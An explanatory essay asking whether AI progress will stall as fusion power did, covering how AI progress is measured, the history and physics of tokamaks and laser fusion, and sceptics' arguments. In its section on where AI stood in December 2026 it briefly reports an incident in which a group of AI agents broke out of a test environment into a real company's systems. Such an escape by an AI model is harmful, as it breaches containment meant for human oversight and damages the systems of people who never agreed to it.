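# Will AI progress slow down as fusion power did, or keep accelerating?

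## What is being forecast and how AI progress is measured

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can write, answer questions, write code and carry out tasks on a computer. They have improved very quickly since about 2019, and forecasters disagree about what comes next. They often argue over whether AI progress will resemble that of nuclear fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei that powers the sun. Fusion machines improved rapidly for three decades, then the leading design stopped setting records, and no fusion plant yet sells electricity. Some forecasters expect AI to follow the same course. Others expect it to keep improving at its present pace as computing power grows, or to speed up because AI systems have begun to help with AI research.

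### Three possible outcomes

A slowdown means the yearly rate of improvement falls and stays lower for several years, though progress need not stop. A steady pace means a quantity grows by the same factor each year, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic chart. On such a chart, each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the value by the same factor. Acceleration means the yearly growth factor rises, so doubling times shrink.

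A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 64 after six years. If the first doubling takes one year, the second two and the third three, it reaches only 8 in the same six years. If the first doubling takes twelve months and each one after that takes a month less than the one before, it reaches 512.

| Year | Slowdown | Steady pace | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
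| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 27 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 32 | 91 |
| 6 | 8 | 64 | 512 |

Even a steady pace, in this sense, is exponential growth. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year gains 32 in its sixth year, more than in the previous five years together. Its yearly growth factor stays at two, although people would ordinarily say that growth like this is accelerating, and its curve bends upwards on a linear scale. So someone who denies that AI is accelerating may still expect enormous change. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year and about 380-fold in five.

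Governments use much the same division. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes three trajectories, in which progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* adds a fourth, in which progress stalls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, gives a precedent for each of the OECD's four trajectories. Passenger aircraft stopped getting faster around 1960, antibiotic discovery slowed after the 1960s, computing power on chips doubled about every two years for five decades, and DNA sequencing improved faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020. The report found little agreement among experts on which trajectory AI will follow.

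AI progress could also slow because developers choose to slow it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called in 2026 for all the leading laboratories to slow down voluntarily. If they did, charts of AI progress would flatten, but that would not be evidence that the technology had reached its limits.

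### How a language model is trained

A language model is a neural network, which turns an input into an output using a very large set of adjustable numbers (parameters) arranged in layers. Training means adjusting those numbers until the outputs are good.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed the network text, much of it from the internet, and the network predicts the missing pieces. Software compares each prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This repeats across trillions of pieces of data and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but its output is often bizarre.

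The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. For the early chatbots, people provided the scores by judging which answers were most useful. Since 2024 developers have relied heavily on checkable tasks, which a computer can quickly mark right or wrong, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program with tests. The model writes out a chain of reasoning, software checks the final answer, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a careers charity's guide updated in October 2026, explains that this did not work earlier because each step of reasoning was too unreliable for models to get near a right answer, so training had nothing to reinforce.

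Models trained this way, known as reasoning models, also do better when they work on a problem for longer. Performance therefore improves with more computing power, whether it is used to train the model or to run it. Developers turn such a model into an agent by giving it memory and tools, such as a web browser, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision.

### Compute, better methods and effective compute

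Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. For the largest models it has grown four- to fivefold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the biggest training runs have passed 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Historically, each tenfold increase has brought roughly the same gain in performance, a pattern researchers call a scaling law, so steady progress has depended on compute multiplying.

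Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same performance with less compute. To combine the two, researchers use effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × gain in efficiency

Suppose a developer uses four times as many calculations to produce a model as it did a year ago, and its methods now need only a third as many for the same result. The new model is as good as one made with the old methods and twelve times the calculations. 80,000 Hours treats these figures as typical of recent years, so effective compute, which combines both gains, grows twelvefold a year.

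The efficiency figure is much less certain than the compute figure because researchers must infer it by comparing many models' results with the compute used to train them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates a sixfold gain each year, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. With training compute growing fourfold a year, that range implies that effective compute grows 8- to 24-fold a year, or about 500- to 14,000-fold over three years. Some new methods also achieve things that the old ones could not have achieved with any amount of compute, and a single multiplier describes those gains poorly.

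### How researchers measure capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks become saturated, meaning that scores have little room left to rise. When FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished problems by leading mathematicians, appeared in 2024, the best systems solved under 2%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had saturated even the benchmark's harder fourth tier. Scores on a saturated benchmark stay flat however fast the models are improving, and the harder test that replaces it has a different scale.

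One remedy is to join many benchmarks together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a statistical method that places models and tests on a single scale, without assuming anything about how fast AI improves. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula behind one such index, for mathematics:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

The odds that a model answers a question correctly are e<sup>a(θ − b)</sup>, where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds on a given question by a fixed factor, so a straight line on this kind of index means steady progress, with the odds multiplying by the same factor each year. The points have no natural unit,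 so Epoch AI set the scale to give Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150.

The time horizon has a more intuitive unit, human working time. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

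The two hours in a two-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people; the agent usually finishes much sooner. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of about that length, and the agent's success rate on individual tasks varies widely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than someone who knows it well, and the tasks are tidier than most paid work. METR also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

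### One history, different curves

The choice of measure can change whether AI progress appears steady or slowing. For example, if a task has twenty steps and any mistake means failure, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task on about 12% of attempts. If its error rate then halves every year, its success rate rises over five years from 12% to 36%, 60%, 78%, 88% and 94%, so progress looks rapid at first and then levels off. Over the same five years, the length of task that the model completes half the time roughly doubles every year, from about 7 steps to 14, 27, 55, 111 and 221.

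Real data show a similar split. In 2026 Epoch AI fitted curves to four measures of AI capability and found that three had bent upwards since 2023, while a straight line best described the fourth. The fourth was WeirdML, a programming test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers have not focused on in training. Its data also go back only about a year before the first reasoning models, so a bend could be hard to see. For the time horizon, one of the three measures that bent upwards, Epoch AI fitted the curve to the logarithm, so even a straight line would have meant exponential growth.

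The apparent pace of progress also depends on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an essay on whether AI could come to improve itself, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit an unchanged pace with a single jump. He thinks that explanation fails once the company's unreleased models are added.

### Inputs, capability and adoption

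People often use "AI progress" to mean growth in inputs, capability or adoption. Inputs are the chips, money and researchers used to build models. Capability is what the models can do. Adoption is how widely they are used across the economy.

AI capability can grow at a different rate from the inputs used to build it. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. But the model assumes that better software alone cannot keep speeding up progress. METR's investigation of Anthropic, which The Indian Express reported in November 2026, suggests a looser link between compute and capability. Benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not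 the cause.

Adoption usually lags behind capability, and the lag varies widely. Programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of their release. Medical systems that match doctors' accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, training and integration into clinics, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The Government Office for Science therefore treats adoption as a separate uncertainty. Two of its five scenarios assume the same slowdown in capability, but AI spreads little in one and significantly in the other.

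Comparing AI with fusion makes it easy to confuse adoption with capability. People who call fusion a failure usually mean that nobody can buy fusion electricity, while those who call AI a success usually point to test scores and solved problems. A fair comparison would set the performance of fusion machines against that of AI models, and sales against sales. Sales already differ sharply, and 80,000 Hours estimates that the leading AI companies take in about $100 billion a year at current rates, a figure that has more than tripled annually for over four years.

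### Where AI stands in December 2026

The technology already works. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, many decades old, and they have also solved one of the Millennium problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Agents find software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and in one incident a large group of agents broke out of a test environment and into a real company's systems. METR measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take people. At a 50% success rate, the best models have passed its 16-hour measurement limit, but at 80% they manage only tasks of about three hours. They also remain weaker at long, loosely defined work that depends on knowing a project and the people in it. Forecasts differ on how quickly these gaps will close.

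## Why fusion power took so much longer than expected

Governments have paid for research on fusion power since the early 1950s, and its pioneers hoped for a prototype reactor within about a decade. By the 1970s, physicists were describing a reactor as always 20 years away, according to *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), a history from the American think tank IFP. Yet from the late 1960s to the mid-1990s, fusion machines improved about as fast as computer chips. Whether fusion is a useful precedent for AI depends on why those improvements did not lead to a power plant.

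### What a fusion reactor must achieve

Atomic nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at very high speed, which in practice means heating the fuel to tens or hundreds of millions of degrees. Most designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because they fuse most easily. At such temperatures the electrons separate from the nuclei, leaving a gas of charged particles called a plasma. The plasma would melt any solid container and cool on touching it, so magnetic confinement uses magnetic fields to hold it away from the walls. Inertial confinement crushes a tiny capsule of fuel, usually with lasers, so that it fuses in the instant before it flies apart.

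In 1955 J. D. Lawson, of Britain's Atomic Energy Research Establishment, calculated how hot and how well insulated a fusion reactor's fuel must be. When deuterium and tritium fuse, a neutron carries off four-fifths of the energy and escapes. A helium nucleus carries the rest and, in a confined plasma, stays and heats the fuel. The plasma also loses energy as radiation. Both the heating and the radiation grow with the square of the density, so which is larger depends only on temperature. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, put the temperature at which they are equal at 4.3 kiloelectronvolts (keV), or about 50 million °C. Below that temperature the fuel cannot keep itself hot, however dense it is.

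A real plasma also leaks heat. Its energy confinement time is the heat it holds divided by the rate at which it loses heat, or roughly how long it would stay hot with the heating off. Lawson's second condition is that density multiplied by confinement time must exceed a threshold, which depends on the temperature. A thin plasma that keeps its heat for seconds can meet this condition, and so can an extremely dense one that lasts less than a billionth of a second. Multiplying by temperature as well gives the most common measure of progress:

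triple product = density × temperature × energy confinement time

*Measuring Progress in Fusion Energy* (Wurzel, 2019) puts the triple product needed for a power plant at about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> keV seconds per cubic metre. The triple product is only a guide, because extra density can make up for a shorter confinement time, but extra temperature cannot make up for a lack of either.

Energy gain, written Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. A gain of 1 is scientific breakeven. In a magnetic machine, a fifth of the fusion energy stays in the plasma and heats it. At a gain of 5, this heating equals the heating from outside, and physicists call this a burning plasma. At ignition, the fusion reactions provide all the heating.

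### Spitzer's plan and the unstable plasma

The American programme began in 1951 with Lyman Spitzer, a Princeton physicist who was working on the hydrogen bomb. He proposed to hold plasma in a figure-of-eight tube wound with magnets, which he called a stellarator, and he planned three of them. Model A would heat a plasma to one million degrees and show whether magnets could hold it. Model B would be larger, and Model C would reach 100 million degrees and serve as a prototype power reactor. Spitzer expected to know within four years whether controlled fusion was possible and, if so, to have Model C running within a decade. This seemed reasonable because physicists had built the first fission reactor four years after discovering fission, and the hydrogen bomb had taken less than three years to develop.

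Spitzer's calculations treated the plasma as a collection of independent particles that flowed smoothly along the magnetic field. But moving charged particles create their own fields, which push on other particles, so small ripples can grow until the plasma escapes. Model A reached about half its intended temperature and lost its plasma much faster than predicted. Model B reached one million degrees but also lost its plasma too quickly. Model C, the intended prototype, also reached only one million degrees, a hundredth of its target, and confined its plasma for a thousandth of a second.

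American spending on fusion rose from $1.1 million in 1953 to nearly $30 million in 1958, but the problem remained unsolved. British researchers announced in 1957 that they had achieved fusion in a machine called ZETA, then withdrew the claim within months because they had misjudged the temperature from a few fast particles. When Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union declassified their work in 1958, all three turned out to be stuck. Theorists spent much of the next decade finding new kinds of instability. Hotter plasmas also seemed to escape faster, which was a bad sign for a reactor that had to be a hundred times hotter.

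The breakthrough came in 1968, when Soviet researchers reported that two tokamaks had heated plasma to 10 million degrees and confined it for up to a fiftieth of a second. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped chamber in which external magnets and a current through the plasma together create the confining field. Western physicists suspected another measurement error, so the Soviet team invited British scientists to bring a new laser thermometer, and the British measurements confirmed the result in 1969. According to *50 Years of Fusion Research*, an account by the American fusion physicist Meade (2009), Princeton converted Model C into a tokamak in six months. By 1972, other countries had 17 tokamaks under construction.

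### Fitted scaling laws

Nobody could explain why tokamaks worked so well, so researchers compared many machines and fitted formulas, called scaling laws, to predict performance from size, shape and magnetic field. Doubling a tokamak's radius, for example, increased the confinement time roughly fourfold. Heat and particles leave a plasma by something like a random walk, which takes four times as long to cover twice the distance. But doubling every dimension of a machine also multiplies its volume by eight, so the cost of better confinement rose steeply.

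The 1973 oil embargo made governments willing to fund fusion research. US funding rose from just under $24 million in 1967 to $316 million in 1977. Between 1976 and 1979, work began on four large tokamaks: TFTR at Princeton, Europe's JET in Britain, JT-60 in Japan and T-15 in the Soviet Union. Meade calls these very large steps, which their builders took before finishing the supporting research. Plasma volume rose from about 1 cubic metre to between 35 and 100, and external heating from 0.1 megawatts to between 20 and 40.

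In 1981, with those machines half built, an important scaling law for confinement failed. Alcator A, a small tokamak at MIT that heated its plasma only with the current running through it, had recently matched the law's optimistic predictions. But when researchers added powerful external heating to other tokamaks, confinement got worse as the power rose. The large machines relied on such heating, so their goals were now in doubt. A year later, West German researchers accidentally discovered H-mode, a state in which the plasma held its heat much better, and ITER's designers later based their plans on it. But physicists could not explain H-mode either, and JT-60 could not enter it until engineers rebuilt the machine.

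### How fast performance improved

*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) lists the best published results from each machine. The triple product rose by a factor of nearly 40,000, from 2.0 × 10<sup>16</sup> in the Soviet T-3 tokamak in 1969 to the tokamak record of 7.9 × 10<sup>20</sup>, set by TFTR. Density rose only threefold, while temperature rose about 140-fold and confinement time about 90-fold. On average, the triple product doubled every 1.7 or 1.8 years, depending on whether the TFTR record dates from February 1995, as the paper's data table has it, or from 1996, as its text does.

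Fusion's supporters often compare this with Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. On average the comparison holds. Doubling every two years from 1969 to 1995 would have given only an 8,000-fold gain. But fusion's growth was far from even:

| Period | Record at the end of the period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1978 | Alcator A, 2.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 1,200-fold | 0.9 years |
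| 1978–1984 | Alcator C, 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 5-fold | 2.6 years |
| 1984–1991 | JET, 6.1 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 5-fold | 3 years |
| 1991–1995 | TFTR, 7.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 1.3-fold | 9 years |

The exact doubling times depend on which machines mark the ends of each period, but that choice can't explain such a large slowdown. A forecaster in 1984 who extended the trend of the previous 15 years would have expected the triple product of a power plant by about 1990. TFTR's record, five years later, was still a sixth of the required level.

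IFP objects to the comparison with Moore's law for a different reason. Chips were already useful when they began doubling, but a machine that barely works will still barely work when it is twice as good. Young technologies usually improve much faster than that. Thomas Edison's light bulbs went from lasting 14.5 hours to nearly 1,400 within about a year, and Guglielmo Marconi increased the range of radio 370,000-fold in seven years. The power output of nuclear fission reactors rose from half a watt in 1942 to 10 million watts in a submarine reactor in 1954. By that standard, fusion improved slowly even in its best years. However, Edison and Marconi could draw on decades of earlier research into electricity, while fusion researchers had to work out plasma physics as they went.

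### The halt after 1997

No tokamak has beaten TFTR's triple product, which was due in large part to an exceptionally high temperature. TFTR's gain in that experiment was only 0.16. JET achieved the highest gain of any tokamak in October 1997, with a lower triple product. It produced 16 megawatts of fusion power with a gain of 0.63 by Wurzel and Hsu's figures, or 0.67 as JET reported it.

JET later set records for total fusion energy, with 59 megajoules in 2021 and 69 in 2023, but its gains were only 0.33 and 0.37. Wurzel and Hsu note that those campaigns aimed for longer pulses and preparation for ITER, not record gain. A critical essay in Inference, a science review, calls the same period stagnation. JET's operators had replaced its carbon wall with beryllium and tungsten, the materials then planned for ITER. Particles from the new wall got into the plasma, and JET took years to regain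 its old performance. The essay also estimates that at least three-quarters of the fusion energy in the 59-megajoule experiment came from fast particles injected by the heating beams, whereas a power plant would need most of its reactions to come from the hot plasma itself. The campaigns' goals therefore don't fully explain the lack of record gains, because JET struggled even to match its earlier results with a more reactor-like wall.

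ITER, a tokamak that more than 30 countries are building in southern France, is meant to go further. It is designed for a gain of 10, and its plasma will fill 840 cubic metres, six times as much as in the largest tokamak now running. The project grew out of Soviet and American diplomacy in the mid-1980s. The first full design, in 1997, would have cost $10 billion. The partners then settled for a smaller machine at an estimated $5 billion, with a third of the power and no plan for ignition.

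| Date of schedule | Planned start of operation | Years away | Planned start with deuterium and tritium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2008 | 11 | – |
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 | – |
| 2009 | 2018 | 9 | 2022 to 2027 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 | 2039 |

ITER's expected start has been about ten years away for almost three decades. According to the US Congressional Research Service, cited in Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear*, the cost has risen from $18 billion to $32.4 billion in 2023 dollars.

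ITER's latest delay came from cracked cooling pipes in a heat shield and had little to do with plasma physics. Leak tests revealed the cracks in 2021, and chlorine left behind by silver plating was partly to blame. According to Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor*, workers had to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe and remove an installed section of the reactor, and the delay added about €5 billion to the cost. However, 24 Канал's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла* reports that by October 2026 six of the nine sections of the reactor's core were in place, and managers expected to install the last in mid-2027, about half a year early.

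### Explanations for the delay

Many fusion researchers blame the delay on a lack of money. In 1976 American planners drew up several programmes that tied the date of a demonstration power plant to the size of the budget. The most aggressive had a plant running in 1990 and the least aggressive in 2005. Another plan, now often called "fusion never", continued existing spending and had no test reactors and no arrival date. US funding peaked at $468.5 million in 1984 and then fell below even that plan's level. The government mothballed a large machine at Livermore in California the day after its builders finished it, then cancelled it without running an experiment. It also cancelled every proposed successor to TFTR, and closed TFTR itself after cutting the fusion budget by $100 million in 1996. The planners' dates depended on budgets that never came, so the missed dates do not show that the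 plans were wrong.

But the trend was already slowing before the budget cuts. The doubling time lengthened from 0.9 to 2.6 years between 1978 and 1984, when budgets were high, although much of the money was going into machines that had not yet produced results. The 1976 planners also did not know that external heating would weaken confinement. Japan rebuilt JT-60 and Europe ran JET for decades, yet neither reached a gain of 1 with real fusion fuel. Meade argues that one of the cancelled American machines, the Compact Ignition Tokamak, would have achieved a gain of 35 for about $0.7 billion, but the gain estimate comes from later modeling, and the machine was never built.

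Laser fusion remained difficult even after its funding increased. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore fires 192 laser beams at a target that holds a small fuel capsule, mainly for research on nuclear weapons. After the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons, annual spending on laser fusion rose from $177 million in 1995 to $508 million in 1999. NIF opened in 2009, five years late, and its scientists were confident of ignition within two years, according to Physics Today's *Lawrence Livermore claims a milestone in laser fusion*. The ignition campaign ended in 2012 without success. The first experiments released far less energy than computer simulations had predicted, and NIF did not get more energy from fusion than its lasers delivered to the target until December 2022. Idealised calculations in the late 1960s had suggested that a one-kilojoule laser pulse would be enough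 for breakeven, but NIF uses about 2,000 times as much energy.

Difficult physics delays a project more when each attempt takes decades. NIF's researchers could change the capsule, the laser pulse or the target from one experiment to the next, and over hundreds of experiments they raised the energy released nearly a thousandfold. Tokamak researchers also made discoveries on existing machines, including H-mode. But to study a burning plasma they needed a much larger machine, and ITER is not due to start using its real fuel until 2039, 33 years after construction began. Dividing the work among many countries slowed ITER further, because each partner insisted on making critical components. The project has been slow even though it has had far more money than any earlier tokamak.

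Fusion also earned no money during its development. Edison could sell a bulb that lasted a few hundred hours, but a tokamak with a gain of 0.6 is no more useful to an electricity company than one with a gain of 0.001. Governments had to cover the whole cost, and their interest faded as the price of oil fell by almost 70% in real terms between 1981 and 1986. Laser fusion kept its funding in the 1990s largely because weapons designers wanted it.

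Physics was probably the main reason progress first slowed, while cost and funding were the main reasons the halt lasted so long. Plasma leaked heat so quickly that each major step needed a bigger machine, and eventually only governments could afford the next one. That machine would bring in no revenue, so governments could postpone it whenever energy was cheap. More money in the 1980s would probably have produced a burning plasma earlier, but there is no evidence that it would have guaranteed an affordable power plant by 1990 or 2005.

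### Progress in laser fusion

NIF's gain rose from about 0.03 in 2017 to 0.09 in February 2021, then jumped to 0.69 six months later. It reached 1.5 in December 2022 and 4.13 in April 2025, when 2.08 megajoules of laser energy released 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy. Gain has doubled roughly every 13 months since 2017, faster than tokamaks improved over their whole rise. The jump in 2021 came as the fuel approached ignition. Once fusion heats the fuel faster than the fuel loses energy, the reaction spreads and a small improvement in compression releases much more energy.

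A better capsule helped achieve the 2025 record. The capsule's carbon shell contains a little tungsten, which protects the fuel from heating too early. In the old design, the tungsten sat in an even layer with sharp edges, and simulations suggested that these edges made the shell mix with the fuel. In the new design, the amount of tungsten rises gradually and then falls again. Two experiments with the new capsule produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the closest comparable experiment with the old one, according to *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026). NIF achieved ignition for the 11th time in June 2026, with a gain of about 3.8, according to LLNL's own record, *Achieving Fusion Ignition*.

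### Why gain in the fuel is not net electricity

NIF's gain counts only the laser energy that reaches the target. Each shot draws about 300 megajoules from the grid, according to Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long awaited fusion milestone*, so even the record shot released only about 3% of the energy that the facility used. A power plant would lose energy again when it turned the heat into electricity. It produces as much electricity as it uses only when

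gain × efficiency of the heating system × efficiency of the generator = 1

If a generator turned 40% of the heat into electricity, NIF would need a gain of about 360 just to power its lasers, with none left to sell, because they deliver only about 0.7% of the energy they draw. To break even in the same way, a plant with 10% efficient lasers would need a gain of 25, and a tokamak with a 50% efficient heating system would need 5. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that practical plants need a gain of at least 20 with magnets or 100 with lasers. At the same efficiencies, both would use about a quarter of their own electricity.

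A laser plant would also have to fire 5 to 20 times a second, according to OKDIARIO's *California fires the world’s largest energy laser at a target*. NIF can fire at its highest energy only once or twice a day. The plant would need a vast supply of cheap capsules. Any plant that burns deuterium and tritium would also have to make its own tritium, and its inner walls would have to withstand years of neutron damage.

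### Private fusion machines

Private investment in fusion rose from about $7 billion in 2024 to $10 billion in 2025, according to an International Atomic Energy Agency estimate reported by Antena 3. The best-funded company, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, is trying to build a much smaller machine than ITER. New superconducting materials allow stronger magnetic fields, which can make up for the smaller size. The company's SPARC tokamak, near Boston, has about a third of ITER's diameter, and its planned magnetic field is at least twice as strong.

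Commonwealth Fusion Systems had raised $4 billion by July 2026, when its SPARC machine was about 80% complete, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. The company expects the first plasma by 2027, but its chief executive had no update on the completion date. If SPARC achieves a gain above 1, it will be the first magnetic machine to do so. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) says that its next machine, a power plant called ARC, would turn 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power into 400 megawatts of net electricity in the early 2030s. These figures come from simulations, and Inference warns that simulations have often been too optimistic about conditions that no machine has yet reached. It also doubts that the strong magnets in a compact tokamak can withstand the forces inside it.

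Helion, a company in Washington state, fires two rings of plasma at each other and aims to draw electricity directly from the magnetic field as the plasma expands. Its Polaris prototype reached 150 million degrees in January 2026 and became the first private machine to show measurable fusion of deuterium and tritium. Helion then aimed to supply the grid by 2028, according to Power Magazine's *Helion Announces Fusion Milestone, Moves Closer to Commercial Deployment*. Neuhauser (2026) reports in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* that by September the company was hedging about when it would sell electricity.

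## The case that AI will slow down as fusion did

Physicists knew the laws that governed fusion machines and had designs they trusted, yet missed their target dates by decades. Some sceptics conclude that AI, which researchers understand less well, will take even longer to reach its goal. Others conclude from fusion that a technology can improve rapidly for years and then stall.

### Whether general AI must come after fusion

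*AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion*, a post from the early 2020s on the discussion forum LessWrong, argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people, was no closer than commercial fusion and probably much further away. According to the post, scientists fully understood the physical laws behind fusion, agreed that an existing blueprint would work, and had tens of billions of dollars to build it. For AGI, it said, nobody agreed on the rules that decide whether it will work, and most experts expected the existing blueprints to fail however far developers scaled them up. The largest AGI projects cost only tens of millions of dollars, which critics often called too expensive.

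The premise about funding has proved wrong. Gary Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, put investment in AI at about half a trillion dollars, some 15 times ITER's estimated cost. Even when the post appeared, one commenter objected that it compared the price of training a single model with that of ITER. A fairer comparison would have counted all of AI researchers' spending on chips over a period as long as ITER's construction. The same commenter argued that funding shows what politicians and the public think of a technology, not how hard it is to build. That objection now applies to AI's high funding, which shows that investors are confident but doesn't show that they are right.

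The premise about blueprints was too strong. A commenter denied that experts agreed tokamaks would ever supply useful energy. The author replied that about 99% of people who had studied fusion would expect a tokamak built with current technology to exceed a gain of 1. Both could be right, since a practical plant needs a gain of about 20, but the post's conclusion was about commercial fusion, which requires more than a gain of 1. AI experts also did not agree that existing designs would fail. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, declared that progress was now all about scale. Marcus, who doubted this, recalls that several of the field's most prominent figures publicly ridiculed him.

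The premise about theory still largely holds, since AI has no equivalent of the equations that describe charged particles in a magnetic field. But fusion physicists still had to rely on fitted scaling laws, much as AI researchers do. Known physics did help them rule out approaches that could never work, as another commenter pointed out, and it gave them a fixed target in Lawson's thresholds. Nobody has a comparable figure for AGI, so its date is very uncertain and could be early or late.

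Other commenters questioned whether a blueprint and a budget help predict which technology will arrive first. In the 1930s Hitler planned a European railway network with a track gauge of three metres, about twice the standard width. It needed no dramatic new technology, yet nobody built it, while engineers did later put people on the moon. Another commenter noted that uncontrolled fusion has existed for about 70 years, in hydrogen bombs, and that only controlled fusion is hard. AGI might not need such delicate control to work. But the same commenter observed that fusion happens naturally in every star, whereas nobody has seen intelligence beyond Earth.

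The author also gave fusion less than an even chance of "positive energy" by 2035, which was ITER's target at the time. ITER has since moved its start with deuterium-tritium fuel to 2039, so the doubt about that project was justified, although NIF passed a gain of 1 in 2022. However, the argument is only that AGI will arrive after commercial fusion, which some companies now promise for the early 2030s. It also gives no reason to expect AI's rate of improvement to fall, though later sceptics have tried to provide one.

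### Scaling as a temporary pattern

Marcus first made his case in March 2022, in an article called *Deep learning is hitting a wall*. He argued that scaling laws are observations, not laws of nature like gravity, and might stop holding, as Moore's law arguably began to do after several decades. He also argued that better word prediction, which the original scaling laws describe, need not bring the deep comprehension he thinks real intelligence requires.

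By February 2025 Marcus believed that AI had hit the wall. The investor Marc Andreessen had said that models were hitting the same ceiling, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had repeated the comparison with Moore's law. Marcus's main evidence was Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It used 15 times as much compute as its predecessor but still made elementary mistakes, such as inventing an earthquake in Montana and mislabelling the parts of a bicycle.

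Grok 3 is weaker evidence of a slowdown than it looks. On past scaling, 15 times as much compute should bring only about 1.2 times the gain from a tenfold increase. A modest improvement at great expense therefore fits the scaling law, and would be a sign of failure only if it were smaller than the law predicts. The example does show how expensive progress becomes when it comes from scale alone, a problem tokamak builders also had as they built ever larger machines.

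Marcus accepted that letting models reason for longer would help for a while on some kinds of problems. He thought it would not be enough, because developers were showing results mainly in mathematics and coding, where they can generate huge amounts of verified training data. He also expected high running costs and persistent errors to disappoint customers. He predicted that many companies would never recover their investments and that there would be a major market correction, "possibly soon".

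His narrowest claim, that developers would need more than bigger models and more data, has held up best. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning supplied much of the improvement. But progress did not stop while developers made the change. Epoch AI (2026) finds that since reasoning models appeared, the best models have gained 14 points a year on its capability index, on which 20 points separate Claude Sonnet 3.5 from GPT-5. The correction had not come by November 2026 either. Experts were still calling investment in AI infrastructure unprecedented, though they also reported fears of a bubble.

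### Training that works only where answers can be checked

In early 2025, other sceptics predicted that larger models would keep getting better at predicting text, but mostly by memorising more facts instead of becoming more intelligent. They expected reinforcement learning to produce tools that were reliable on the tasks developers trained them for but failed on others. Getting models to reason or work for longer would require a steep increase in compute each time, and the models would never learn a general method for staying on course. AGI would therefore have to wait for new ideas, probably until the 2030s.

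Sceptics also cited the poor results hobbyists got in early 2023, when they tried to build agents by connecting language models to simple programs that prompted them to pursue a goal. The sceptics reasoned that if the models had any real capacity for independent work, even these crude programs would have revealed it. Developers have since had much more success with agents by training models for such work, so the early failures showed only what the models of 2023 could do.

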